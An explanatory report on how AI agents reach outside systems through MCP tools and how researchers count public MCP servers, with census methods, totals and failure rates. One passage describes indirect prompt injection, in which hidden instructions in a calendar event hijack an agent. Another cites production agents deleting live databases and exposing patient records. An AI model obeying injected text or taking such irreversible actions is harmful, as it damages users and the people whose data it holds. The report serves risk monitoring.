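# Counts of AI tool integrations as a measure of what agents can reach

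## How an agent reaches an outside system

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, usually with a large language model choosing which tool to call and when. A tool is a single function, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The model itself produces only text, which tools turn into actions such as changing a calendar entry or transferring money. Developers publish many tools on the open web, and researchers have started counting them to learn how much agents can do. Whether this count measures how many different systems agents can act on depends on what happens between a tool's publication and its use.

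Most of the software agents act on has an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests it accepts from other programs. Google Calendar's API, for example, accepts requests to list, create and change events. To show which user it is acting for, the requesting program attaches a credential, often a string of characters called an access token. Under OAuth, the standard Google uses, a user signs in and approves a list of permissions called scopes, and the program receives a token that works only within those scopes.

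The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and call outside tools. It replaces the separate code a developer could otherwise write to connect each application to each API. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). In July 2026 the maintainers released a stateless version, in which no session links requests and each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

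An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools over the protocol. The client is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, that connects to servers on the model's behalf. (Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for the component inside it that holds one connection.) A local server, such as one that lets an agent open files on a laptop, runs on the user's own machine and typically serves one client. A remote server is available at a web address and serves many clients at once.

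### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "move Thursday's review to Friday at ten and tell the customer" into an AI application that is already connected to Google Calendar. Google runs a remote MCP server for such connections. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools on it, including `search_events`, `create_event`, `update_event` and `delete_event`.

Before the user types anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. The client merges the lists from all its servers and makes the combined list available to the model.

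To move the review, the agent first needs the event's identifier, so the model outputs a call to `search_events`. The model itself has no line to Google. The client intercepts the call, attaches the user's access token and sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server, a proxy in the terms of Google's *MCP Reference*, puts the request to the Calendar service and translates the response into a form that the application can use. Now the model has the identifier and outputs a second call. Without its headers and bookkeeping fields, the request is short:

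```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_event",
            "arguments": {"eventId": "abc123",
                          "startTime": "2026-12-11T10:00:00"}}}
```

An agent that moves a meeting may not need a separate step to tell the customer. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, `update_event` emails all attendees by default, through an optional notification setting, so the call that moves the meeting also notifies the customer if they are on the invitation. If the customer isn't on the invitation, the agent needs a mail tool, such as `send_message` on the separate server described in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, and the user has to grant that server its own scopes.

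A person may still have to approve a call before it changes anything. Google's servers pause before sensitive actions, including changes to shared calendar events, and return a form for the user to approve. The client shows the form, then sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. This procedure is largely Google's choice, since Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a human should always be able to deny a call but does not mandate any particular way of involving one. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user selecting one. Once the call has gone through, the client passes the server's reply to the model, which writes the user a confirmation.

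Users and developers find servers like these in registries, where publishers list what they have built. The official registry, which the MCP project runs, holds only metadata: a server's name, a description, and a pointer to a software package or web address, according to Model Context Protocol. A connector is an integration that an AI or software vendor offers inside its own product. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, so an agent may affect a system for which it has no tool. An endpoint of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a web address where one agent accepts work from another.

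### What reach means

An agent's reach is the set of systems on which it can carry out an operation, with the authority it has there. Comparisons that leave out any part of this definition are misleading. For example, suppose two agents connect to Google's Calendar server, one with a token for the scope `calendar.events.readonly` and the other with a token for `calendar.events`. Each agent counts as having one integration, but only the second can cancel a meeting. The second agent's reach is greater still if the person who signed in is an executive assistant who can edit a whole department's calendars, because Google's server inherits that person's permissions even though the scope is the same.

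An agent's reach can also grow without changing the count of servers, because an existing server can add tools. According to Drag's *Gmail MCP Server*, a vendor's guide based on Google's documentation, the Gmail server had ten tools in July 2026, and none of them could send mail. Google's current list has thirty, including tools that send, forward and reply to messages, move them to the trash, and create filters.

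Reach is separate from how capable the underlying model is and from how much an agent does unsupervised. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP tools, makes the same distinctions in slightly different terms. Stein defines autonomy as the ability to work without outside direction, which depends on how someone has configured the system. A coding agent, for example, can take many steps on one prompt or stop for permission at each. Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and pursue it over a long period, which depends on the model, its memory and how much text it can take in at once. The action space is the set of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools. Reach is the action space with an explicit account of what the agent is authorized to do. A mediocre model with a token for the company's payment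 account therefore has more reach than a brilliant model without tools.

### From a listing to a consequence

Several things have to be true before an agent uses a published integration to change something that matters, and different people have the evidence for each.

| Condition | What would show it | Who can see that |
|---|---|---|
| The integration exists | A listing or a code repository | Anyone |
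| It runs | A reply to a connection attempt | Anyone who installs or probes it |
| An agent has a connection to it | The client's configuration | The user, the employer, the AI vendor |
| The agent has authority to use it | Granted scopes and account permissions | The user, an administrator, the service |
| The agent calls it | Logs of tool calls | The client's vendor, the server's operator |
| The call has consequences | The state of the outside system | The system's owner and the people affected |

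A raw count covers only the first row, because the official registry is "a metadata catalog", as its Model Context Protocol working group puts it, and hosting or running the servers' code is outside the group's remit. An entry shows that somebody registered a server, which is some evidence that the server worked for somebody at the time.

An observer could connect to every public server and read its tool list. This would show whether the server runs and which operations it offers, but not whether a particular caller is allowed to use them. Google's sample `tools/list` request for the Calendar server includes no credential, while its sample `update_event` call includes an access token, and Google's troubleshooting notes cover the case where listing the tools succeeds but calling them fails with an authorisation error. The protocol also allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's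 scopes permit, so two observers with different accounts could correctly count different numbers of tools on the same server.

Tool calls are recorded mostly in private logs, which outsiders cannot see. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, a request to a remote server has had to carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, which lets a company's gateway meter requests without parsing their contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The form of a request is also a poor guide to its consequences. The same `update_event` call, with the same two arguments, can move a reminder to water the plants or a surgeon's operating slot.

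### The case for counting

Risk monitors, such as government institutes and financial regulators, care about reach because the same model error does more harm with some tools than with others. Suppose the model misreads which Thursday the user meant. If its tool only reads the calendar, the user gets a wrong answer and may well notice. With `update_event`, the agent moves the wrong meeting and the attendees get an email. If the agent has a tool for deleting database records or sending cryptocurrency, a similar mistake can be impossible to undo. Stein cites incidents in which production agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes them to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. On this view, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, but that misbehaviour can affect outside systems only through the agent's tools.

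The argument applies to attacks as well as mistakes. Google warns that an event from an unverified source may contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent reading it, which is known as indirect prompt injection. An attacker who succeeds can use whatever tools the agent has. Scale increases the risk because many agents run on the same few models, so a flaw introduced by one update could appear on the same day in every agent that uses the updated model. The damage would depend on what those agents can write to, delete or pay from.

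A monitor wants to know what agents in general can reach, but cannot see most of what the table above lists. Counting public tools looks like a good substitute. Stein writes that "tools define an AI agent's action space", and gives the example that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code tool with an API token. If agents act only through tools, and developers publish tools with dates attached, then the number of public tools should rise as agents become able to act on more kinds of system. Tools may even become public before they reach mainstream use. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, ten days after the protocol's release. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. Stein concludes from such data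 that agents in early 2026 had access to 36 times as many public tools as a year before.

The claim can hold even if the list is incomplete. Stein treats the public tools as a lower bound, since companies also build private ones, and a lower bound can still be a good indicator if it moves with the total. However, the later conditions must hold at a steady rate. If each server leads to one outside system, agents affect roughly N × p / d systems through public servers, where N is the number of listed servers, p is the share of them that meet every other condition in the table, and d is the average number of those working servers that lead to the same system. If N grows tenfold while p halves and d rises fivefold, the count rises by 900 per cent but agents affect the same number of systems as before.

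In Stein's Google Drive example, two of the three routes to the user's files, the browser and the code tool, are general-purpose, and neither would be listed as a Google Drive integration. An agent with a browser and the right passwords can act on systems for which nobody has published a server, so reach can also grow while N stays the same.

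## How public servers are counted

Counts of public MCP servers published in 2026 range from 2,297 verified repositories to 414,733 directory entries. Most of this spread comes from differences in what each researcher treated as one item, where they looked and what they excluded, and little of it comes from error.

### Listings, version records, servers and tools

A listing is one entry in a registry or directory, and several listings may lead to the same server. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 414,733 listings from 17 directories. They dropped listings whose code repository was empty, was inaccessible or held only documentation, which left 368,754. They then merged listings that pointed to the same repository, which left 124,267 distinct projects, about one for every three valid listings.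 One Chinese directory, mcpmarket.cn, supplied 137,327 of the raw listings, more than the total number of distinct projects.

The official registry keeps a record for every version of a server, and its public interface returns all of these records unless the caller filters them. For *MCP Registry Census*, Sinha (2026) downloaded 84,241 version records on 28 August 2026, which belonged to only 25,423 servers. One server had 1,175 versions. Counting version records as servers overstates the size of the registry more than threefold and can distort other statistics much more. For example, the rate of duplicate descriptions is 74.6 per cent over version records but 3.6 per cent over servers.

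Most researchers count code repositories as a stand-in for servers, but the two don't match exactly. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) warn that a single repository can contain several servers. Other servers have no public repository. In Sinha's census, 5,755 servers link to none, so a count of repositories would leave out more than a fifth of the official registry.

A server can offer many tools, so tool totals are several times higher than server totals. Researchers can't count tools from the official registry, which holds only metadata. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. Researchers have to look for tools in documentation, directories, source code or running servers instead.

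### How researchers make a census

The official registry is the easiest source to count in full because anyone can read it without an account. A program requests up to 100 records at a time. Each reply includes a cursor, a marker that the program sends back to get the next page, until no pages remain. Kraishan reached the end after 727 pages. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, also recorded whether each run had finished, so that the count from an incomplete run would be treated only as a lower bound.

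The interface shows only the registry's current state, so nobody can use it to find out how many servers the registry held at an earlier date. Sorting the servers by publication date doesn't help, because the registry resets that date whenever a publisher releases a new version. Bharti (2026) first relied on that date for *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* and got results that were plausible and consistent but wrong. The published analysis instead uses copies saved by a program that had checked the registry every four hours since 30 April 2026 and stored a copy when something changed. This gave Bharti 120 observations over 89 days.

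Most of the code for public MCP servers is on GitHub, which has no category for them, so researchers search for text that suggests a repository contains one. Stein looked for repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) and the phrase "mcp server" in the name, description, documentation or tags. He added the servers on Smithery, a registry with an open interface, and checked two well-known lists, whose 1,366 servers were all in the other sources too. Tounoussi and colleagues searched inside the code, for example for the settings that tell a client how to launch a server. A stricter search finds far fewer repositories. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) contains only 2,297 verified repositories, some of which are clients, or gateways that relay traffic between other programs.

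Counting the servers listed in directories usually requires a crawler. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, read each directory's index, opened every server's page and followed the link to its code, waiting 30 to 60 seconds between requests. They also searched npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, for every package with "mcp" in its name. Because those letters can appear for other reasons, they kept only the packages that depended on a known MCP software kit. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead looks for running servers that respond over the internet.

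After collecting the entries, researchers remove duplicates. The simplest method is to standardize the repository addresses and merge entries that share one. In *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by comparing text from the servers' code and configuration files, grouping servers with very similar text and keeping one from each group. This catches copies under different addresses, which address matching counts as separate servers.

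Researchers then remove invalid entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,630 entries and kept 8,401, of which 8,060 were servers and the rest clients. Such filters can remove servers that work. Stein excluded repositories without stars, and Kraishan found 7,156 servers in the official registry that had no stars. Tang and colleagues required an accessible repository, and only 2,906 of Smithery's 10,338 entries passed their checks. A hosted server whose owner keeps the code private would fail the repository requirement even if agents use it every day.

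### The main totals

Two more counts appeared in 2026. *Automation's Early Footprint*, from the AI company Cohere, combined seven directories to study which kinds of work developers have built tools for. *Rethinking MCP Security*, by Chen, An and colleagues, expanded the MCPZoo collection.

| Count | Date of data | Sources | Raw entries | Servers after cleaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
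| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | Six registries | 67,057 | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Directories | 17,630 | 8,060 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | December 2025 | Eight directories | 129,059 | 56,053 | – |
| Stein | February 2026 | GitHub, Smithery, two lists | 73,338 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Cohere | May 2026 | Seven directories | – | 123,069 | 696,291 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Five directories, six package stores, code search | – | 78,302 candidates | 284,845 records |
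| Chen and colleagues | By July 2026 | Public repositories | 113,927 | 64,611 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | By October 2026 | 17 directories | 414,733 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

Li and Gao's total of 67,057 probably counts a server once for each registry that lists it, although it looks like a count of distinct servers. Half a year later, Wu and colleagues crawled five of the same six sources and three others, and found only 56,053 distinct servers. The choice of unit can also change the direction of a trend. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 versions of MCPZoo, the raw total fell by 12 per cent while the number of distinct servers rose by 15 per cent.

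Cohere counted more than six times as many servers as Stein, using data collected three months later. Growth explains little of the difference, since Stein started with 73,338 candidates and kept about a quarter of them. He removed repeats and repositories without stars, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check that each remaining entry was a server rather than documentation or unrelated code, and dropped servers whose documentation did not clearly describe their tools. Requiring stars and clear documentation arguably brings Stein's total closer than Cohere's to what agents use. Tounoussi and colleagues call their entries "candidate" servers because they have not yet measured how many are false positives, and they say that the total describes their dataset, not the population.

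The tool totals also depend on where the researcher looked. Stein took tools from documentation and found about nine per server. Cohere recorded the tools that directories listed, about six per server. Tang and colleagues analysed source code in seven programming languages and found twelve per server. Afsar ran a random sample of local servers from the official registry and sent each a `tools/list` request; those that answered had an average of fourteen tools and a median of eight, and one had 300. These are different sets of servers, so the method accounts for only part of the variation. But much of the more than sevenfold difference between Stein's 177,436 tools and the 1,328,233 that Tang and colleagues found comes from reading code instead of documentation, so it does not show that agents' tools multiplied that much within months. A tool can also appear twice within one dataset, because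 Tounoussi and colleagues store what a directory lists and what a running server reports as separate records.

Stein's growth figure, from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, avoids this problem because it uses one method throughout. But he read the documentation of older servers on 1 October 2025 and of newer ones on 1 February 2026, and dated every tool by its server's creation. The early counts therefore omit servers that disappeared before he looked, which makes growth look faster. They also include tools that developers added to surviving servers later, which makes growth look slower. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

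Tracking a single directory is also unreliable, because directories grow at very different rates. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of the main directories in early 2025, and Tang and colleagues recorded them again in 2026. Glama grew 18-fold, from 3,356 entries to 61,213, and PulseMCP grew sevenfold, from 3,164 to 22,021. MCP.so, the largest at the start, grew less than fourfold, from 4,774 to 17,858, and Smithery grew by a similar factor. These directories cover much the same kind of software, so much of the difference in growth must come from how each one finds and admits entries.

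### The official registry as a series

Repeated counts of one registry are easier to compare because they share a source and a unit. The official Model Context Protocol registry launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and several people have since counted it in full. The most recent figure comes from *Which MCP servers are actually installed?* (AgentMarketIndex, 2026), a page on a site that tracks what agents pay for.

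| Date in 2026 | Servers | Counted by | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 3,510 | Bharti | – |
| 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar | 174 |
| 28 July | 18,966 | Bharti | 173 |
| 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar | 207 |
| 28 August | 25,423 | Sinha | 215 |
| 5 December | 78,140 | AgentMarketIndex | 532 |

Three people produced the counts up to August using separate programs, and their results fit together well. Kraishan's census, also from August, found 21,643 servers, about 2,500 fewer than Afsar's, most likely because Kraishan counted earlier. Kraishan gives only the month, but at the rate of growth between 28 July and 22 August, the registry would have reached 21,643 servers on about 10 August. A difference in method is a less likely explanation, because both researchers paged to the end and counted servers rather than versions. Leaving out servers that their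 publishers had marked as deprecated would change little, since Sinha found only 268 of them at the end of the month.

The December figure is the newest available, but it is less certain. AgentMarketIndex describes it as deduplicated listings from the official registry, plus a handful of entries from a payment protocol's directory. It implies that the registry tripled in 99 days and that the daily rate of additions more than doubled. The registry may have grown that fast, but AgentMarketIndex may also be merging fewer entries than the earlier researchers did. The figure can't be a plain count of version records, because there were already 84,241 in August. Another complete sweep of the registry would show how much it has grown.

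Entries rarely leave the registry. Bharti saw 19,099 different server names over the 89 days, and 18,966 of them were still active in the registry at the end. The series is therefore close to a running total of all servers ever registered, including those that no longer start.

### Estimating what the lists miss

Researchers can estimate the total number of public servers by comparing two independent lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If list A is a random draw from all public servers, it should contain the same share of list B as it does of the whole population. The population is then roughly the size of A divided by the share of B that A contains.

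Cohere reports that its dataset contains 85 per cent of the 56,053 distinct servers in the December 2025 version of MCPZoo. If the dataset contains the same share of all public servers, its 123,069 servers imply a total of about 145,000, of which Cohere missed about 22,000.

Cohere's overlap figures don't quite add up. Cohere says that roughly 66,000 of its 123,069 servers are missing from MCPZoo, which leaves about 57,000 shared servers, more than the 56,053 that MCPZoo contains. But it also says that it has 85 per cent of MCPZoo's servers, which is only about 47,600. Wu and colleagues may have merged near-copies that Cohere counted separately, so that several of Cohere's servers match one of MCPZoo's. The figures would agree if each matched MCPZoo server corresponded to 1.2 of Cohere's on average. If that ratio held across the whole dataset, Cohere would have about 103,000 servers by MCPZoo's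 standard, and the estimate would fall to about 121,000.

The larger problem is that the lists aren't independent. Cohere and MCPZoo both drew on public directories, and those directories copy from common sources. The Model Context Protocol documentation tells directory operators to fetch the official registry regularly, for example once an hour, and keep their own copy. A server on one list is therefore much more likely to be on another, which makes the overlap too high and the estimate too low.

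The resulting error can be large. Suppose there are 200,000 servers, half of them well publicised and half in obscure repositories. Two crawlers each find 90 per cent of the publicised servers and 5 per cent of the obscure ones, so each lists 95,000. Even if the crawlers never copy from each other, their lists will share about 81,250 servers, or 85.5 per cent. The formula then gives a population of 111,000, a little over half the true number. An overlap like the one Cohere reports is therefore possible even if there are a very large number of servers that hardly any crawler finds.

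The time between the two collections biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Some servers in the December collection had probably gone by May, so Cohere could not have found them, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate also depends on which lists are compared. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama using data from March 2025 and found only 862 servers in all three, while 3,494 were in MCP.so alone. Lists that different would suggest that each had missed most of what existed. Given these biases, 145,000 is best read as a rough minimum for servers that are public somewhere. The method can't estimate the number of private servers, since they can't appear on either list.

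### Growth that adds no reach

The number of servers can rise because agents can act on more systems or because servers have become easier to write. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its repository had any of four traces: a line crediting an AI agent as co-author of a change, a configuration file for an AI coding tool, a contribution from a known AI account, or an explicit mention of such a tool in the record of changes. To follow the trend, he used only traces from a repository's first 30 days. The share of new servers with such a trace rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

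The 62 per cent includes every server with a detected AI contribution, however small, so it is not the share that AI wrote by itself. It leaves out servers whose developers used AI without leaving a trace. Part of the increase may come from developers switching to coding agents that sign their work, which are easier to detect than tools that suggest lines in an editor. Even so, a tenfold rise in just over a year is hard to explain without a real change in how people write servers. Claude accounts for 69 per cent of the AI-assisted servers.

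AI-assisted servers also have more tools. Stein's dataset contains 5,494 of them with 64,489 tools, or about twelve each, against about eight for the rest. AI assistance may therefore raise tool counts faster than server counts, although the types of server that people build with AI could also explain the difference. When servers become easier to write, developers can cover obscure systems that nobody would have bothered with before, which adds reach. They can also write more servers for systems that are already covered, such as Gmail, for which Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send email. Both raise the total equally. Stein also notes that if agents become good enough to write reliable tools whenever they need them, developers may publish fewer, and the public count could fall while reach grows.

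Publishing has also become easier. Before the official registry opened, a developer who wanted to be found had to submit a server to separate directories or wait for their crawlers. Now one registration can add a listing in every directory that copies the registry. In Sinha's census, 14,063 of the 15,709 publishers had registered only one server, which suggests that many people are trying out publishing. The ten largest publishers had 15.5 per cent of the registry, or nearly 400 servers each on average, which is hard to imagine without automation.

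Much of the official registry's growth may also come from developers registering old servers late. Wu and colleagues had already found 56,053 distinct servers elsewhere in December 2025, more than twice as many as the official registry contained eight months later. The registry could in principle have grown from 3,510 to 25,423 between April and August without anyone writing a new server. Some of the added servers were certainly new, but the registry's totals alone can't show how many.

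### From local to remote servers

Afsar compared the registry entries that offered only a package to install locally with those that offered only a remote web address. On 14 July 2026, 50.4 per cent of servers were local only and 42.6 per cent were remote only. By 22 August, the local-only share had fallen to 43.6 per cent and the remote-only share had risen to 49.7 per cent. About 5 per cent offered both on each date. Remote-only servers made up nearly two-thirds of the net increase in servers between the two dates. Afsar declines to call this a trend because it rests on two snapshots 39 days apart.

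Counting version records rather than servers also changes the apparent share of local servers. In Kraishan's census, 73.1 per cent of version records included a package and only 35.9 per cent a remote address, which makes the registry look mostly local. In Afsar's August figures, which count servers, 48.7 per cent had a package and 54.8 per cent a remote address. The figures probably differ because packages go through more releases and because version records include the registry's earlier months, when local servers may have been more common.

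The shift to remote servers makes several counting methods less complete. A company can offer a remote server without publishing its code or a package, so searches of GitHub and npm may not find it. Afsar's test could start only local servers from npm, and the share of the registry it covered fell from 35.1 per cent to 30.7 per cent between the two sweeps, even though the number of such servers grew. A remote server can also change without affecting the count. Kraishan found 370 servers whose web address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an installed client gets no notice of them.

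## Abandoned, broken and duplicate servers

Registries still list servers that have stopped working, and several working servers may connect to the same outside system. Both make server counts larger than the number of systems agents can reach. Researchers have measured how many local servers start, but they have rougher figures for remote ones and have hardly begun to measure how many servers connect to the same system.

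### Starting 400 local servers

To test what share of listed servers run at all, Afsar drew a random sample of 400 in August 2026 from the 7,258 active local servers in the official registry that come as npm packages. A program launched each server, tried to open a connection with MCP's standard handshake and requested the list of tools. It supplied no credentials, repaired nothing and tried each server only once.

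| Outcome | Servers in the sample | Share | Implied number among 7,258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% | 3,540 |
| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% | 2,720 |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% | 960 |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% | 40 |

About 3,540 of the 7,258 servers counted therefore start unaided. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true number is probably between 3,200 and 3,900. Servers that need credentials arguably belong in the total as well. A company's payroll server, for example, should require a password, which its intended user has. Including these servers raises the estimate to about 4,500, or 62 per cent of the count.

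Even 62 per cent may be too low, because Afsar's program recorded a failure after a single slow download. Wu and colleagues, who ran servers in isolated containers, name missing configurations and hard-coded file paths as common reasons for failure. A user could often supply a missing setting in a minute. But the test was lenient in another respect, since Afsar's program called no tool that changes anything, and a server would therefore pass even if the service behind it had closed.

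Afsar also ran the program on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of official examples and popular community projects, and 16 (66.7 per cent) started. Afsar treats the gap of 17.9 points as the bias from studying well-known servers. Well-known servers plausibly do start more often, but 24 servers are too few to measure the size of the bias. Even if there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

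The share of servers that run also depends on how much effort goes into repairing them. Chen and colleagues had a team of AI agents diagnose and repair servers that would not start, and got 37,288 of 64,611 running, or 58 per cent. Seven months earlier, in the same project's first release, Wu and colleagues had verified 16,356 running servers, equal to 29 per cent of their distinct total. The increase is more likely due to better repair software than to servers being in better condition. Because agents made these repairs, a broken server isn't necessarily out of an agent's reach.

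The 48.8 per cent figure covers only local npm servers, which made up less than a third of the registry's 24,135 servers, so it can't be used to estimate how many servers in the whole registry worked in August. Remote servers fail for different reasons. A local server is a package that npm keeps available even if its developer has lost interest, and it fails when something on the user's machine or in its dependencies is incompatible. A remote server works only while its operator keeps it running. Estimating the share of remote servers that work requires separate tests.

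### Remote servers that come and go

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest such test, which tried 1,869 remote servers from the Smithery registry once a week for three months. The share that were usable fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth, a net loss of about 3 per cent of the working servers each week. The main errors were "bad request" and "internal server error", which Liu and colleagues attribute to updates that broke compatibility. A "bad request" error means that the server rejected the form of the message, so some of these servers may still have worked for a client that sent the right one. The sample came from keyword searches on one platform, and the rate of loss may be higher or lower among other remote servers.

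*Exposed by Design* reports a much faster loss. Its scanner confirmed 464 internet-facing servers on 21 July 2026, and three days later 193 of them (41.6 per cent) no longer responded as MCP servers. The paper suggests reasons other than abandonment: some servers were temporary website previews, some ran on hosting platforms that restart programs, some were on developers' laptops, and some existed only during an automated test.

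The totals from the paper's four scans also suggest that each scan missed many running servers, so the 41.6 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share that shut down between the third and fourth scans. The scans were three days apart and confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, 640 different ones in all. The last scan found only 25 servers that the third had not. If two-fifths of servers really shut down every three days while the ecosystem was growing, many more new ones should have appeared. The first two scans found at most 212 servers between them, and at least 151 of those appeared in neither of the last two. The first scan used fewer sources, which may explain some of the variation. Servers with critical security faults disappeared less often (9 of 41).

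In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines, and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. The addresses were search results for MCP-like text, so many of the other 72 per cent had probably never been MCP servers and cannot be counted as dead ones.

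The researchers' closer look at 1,118 live servers that let new clients register themselves is more informative. After they removed 387 redundant addresses, 731 servers remained. Of these, 207 had connection or execution failures, and strict company access controls kept the researchers out of another 316. Outside testers cannot use those 316 servers, but employees' agents may use them every day.

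### Abandoned projects

Many listings never led to a usable server. Guo and colleagues removed inactive forks (copies of somebody else's repository), placeholders and projects without executable code, and about half of their 17,630 entries remained. In MCP.so, 43.4 per cent of 16,646 server records passed this filter, compared with 26.4 per cent of 14,280 in MCP Market. These two directories alone add up to more than 17,630, so the overall total presumably counts a project once even if several directories list it. The study's finding that more than half of entries are low-value applies to directories in 2025, and a count restricted to working code would already exclude most of the low-value entries.

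Guo and colleagues also found that 21.9 per cent of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of abandonment because they collected the data in 2025 and MCP had existed only since November 2024, so hardly any server could have been idle for that long. The figure may include older projects that added MCP support without a recorded change, or the dates may refer to something else. The finding that 40.9 per cent had an update within the previous 90 days does not have this problem.

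Kraishan found 17,190 servers in the official registry with a GitHub repository, and for 2,548 of them (14.8 per cent) the repository no longer existed or was no longer public. That rate is high for a registry less than a year old, but a missing repository doesn't prove that the server has stopped working. The developer may have made the code private while the npm package or the hosted server stayed available. A repository can also remain online for years after its server has stopped working. Long neglect was still uncommon in August 2026, when the median repository had last been changed 16 days before. Neglected projects will probably make up more of the registry as it ages.

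### Double listings, copied code and rival servers

A count can include the same server twice, two servers with the same code, or two Gmail servers from different developers. All three are duplicates in some sense, but they affect the measurement of reach differently.

Double listings are the easiest to remove. Guo and colleagues found 41.9 per cent of projects in more than one directory, and researchers can merge most of these by comparing repository addresses. Duplicate remote servers are harder to identify because one server can respond at several web addresses. The 387 redundant addresses that Zhou and colleagues removed included domain names and numerical addresses for the same machine, and multiple running copies of one server. They made up more than a third of the 1,118 servers examined, so counting every address as a server could give a total that is far too high.

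*Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,508 MCP repositories pair by pair to find copied code, leaving out pairs by the same developer. It scored each pair from 0 to 100 on two measures. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of distinct code tokens (words and symbols) in the two repositories that appear in both. The other, ssdeep, detects long stretches of code that survive small edits. The researchers inspected 20 pairs by hand in each band of similarity and called a pair a clone only if it shared substantial working code, rather than standard setup code. They judged 12 of the 20 inspected pairs with Jaccard scores of at least 80 to be clones, and 17 of the 20 with ssdeep scores in that range.

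The rates of 60 and 85 per cent apply only to the most similar pairs of repositories, not to all servers. Only 441 of the 7,508 repositories (5.9 per cent) belong to such a pair on the Jaccard measure, and 391 on ssdeep, so removing the copies among them would barely change a count.

There may be many more copies among less similar pairs. In the Jaccard band from 40 to 60, which contains 107,481 pairs, 5 of the 20 inspected pairs were clones. If that rate holds across the band, it contains about 27,000 clone pairs. The number of pairs is a poor guide to the number of repositories, however. If 230 developers each adapted the same template, their repositories would form about 27,000 pairs but make up only 3 per cent of the dataset. The same number of pairs could also be spread over most of the repositories.

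Afsar looked for copies in the text that models read and found none across servers. The 195 servers that started had 2,756 tools with distinct names and descriptions. Of these, 2.8 per cent had wording very similar to another tool's, but the other tool was always on the same server, as with a family of tools for listing, reading and creating the same kind of record.

Both results can be true. If a developer copied a server and rewrote its descriptions, Kim and colleagues could detect the clone but Afsar could not. Afsar's sample was also too small to contain many clones. Kim and colleagues found 758 pairs with a Jaccard score of at least 80. A random sample of 195 repositories from their dataset would contain an average of 0.5 such pairs, so Afsar would probably have found none even if every developer who copied a server had kept the original wording.

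But if there are 27,000 looser clone pairs, the same draw would contain about 18 of them. The absence of similar descriptions would then suggest that developers often copy code to build a server for something else. This is only a possibility, because the two studies cover different populations. It matters for reach because a developer who reuses a Gmail server's login code to connect agents to a hospital's booking system has added a system that agents can reach, even though the code is copied.

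Rival servers for the same service, by contrast, make the count overstate what agents can reach. These servers may share no code and all work, so the cleaning steps described so far leave them in the count. But an agent that can already send mail from a Gmail account reaches no additional system through a second Gmail server with the same permissions. In the formula N × p / d, rival servers raise d, the number of working servers that lead to the same system.

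The effect of dead servers also depends on how many rival servers each system has. Suppose a registry lists 100 servers: 20 each for Gmail, Slack and GitHub, and one each for 40 obscure systems. These servers give access to 43 systems. If half of each group is dead, the 50 working servers give access to 23 systems, because Gmail, Slack and GitHub each still have 10 working servers, while 20 of the obscure systems have none. If developers then add 100 working Gmail servers, the number of listings doubles but the number of accessible systems stays at 23. Rival servers do make access harder to cut off, since an agent that loses one Gmail server can use another.

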